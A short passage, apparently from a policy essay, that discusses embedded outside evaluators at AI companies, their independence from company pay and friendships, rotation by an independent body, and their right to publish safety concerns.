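Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company. An annual auditor mostly reconstructs decisions from records, whereas an embedded evaluator could see a test result in time to act on it. At OpenAI, an outsider might have recognised the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, or at least been more willing to raise them.

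An evaluator who works closely with the same company team for a year may become reluctant to criticise friends, and one whom the company selects and pays has a financial reason to hold back criticism, as any contractor does. An independent body could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators, paying them and rotating them between companies.

Embedded evaluators' right to publish may matter even more. If they needed the company's approval, as OpenAI's outside testers do, they might know that management had overruled a safety objection but be unable to tell anyone outside the company.
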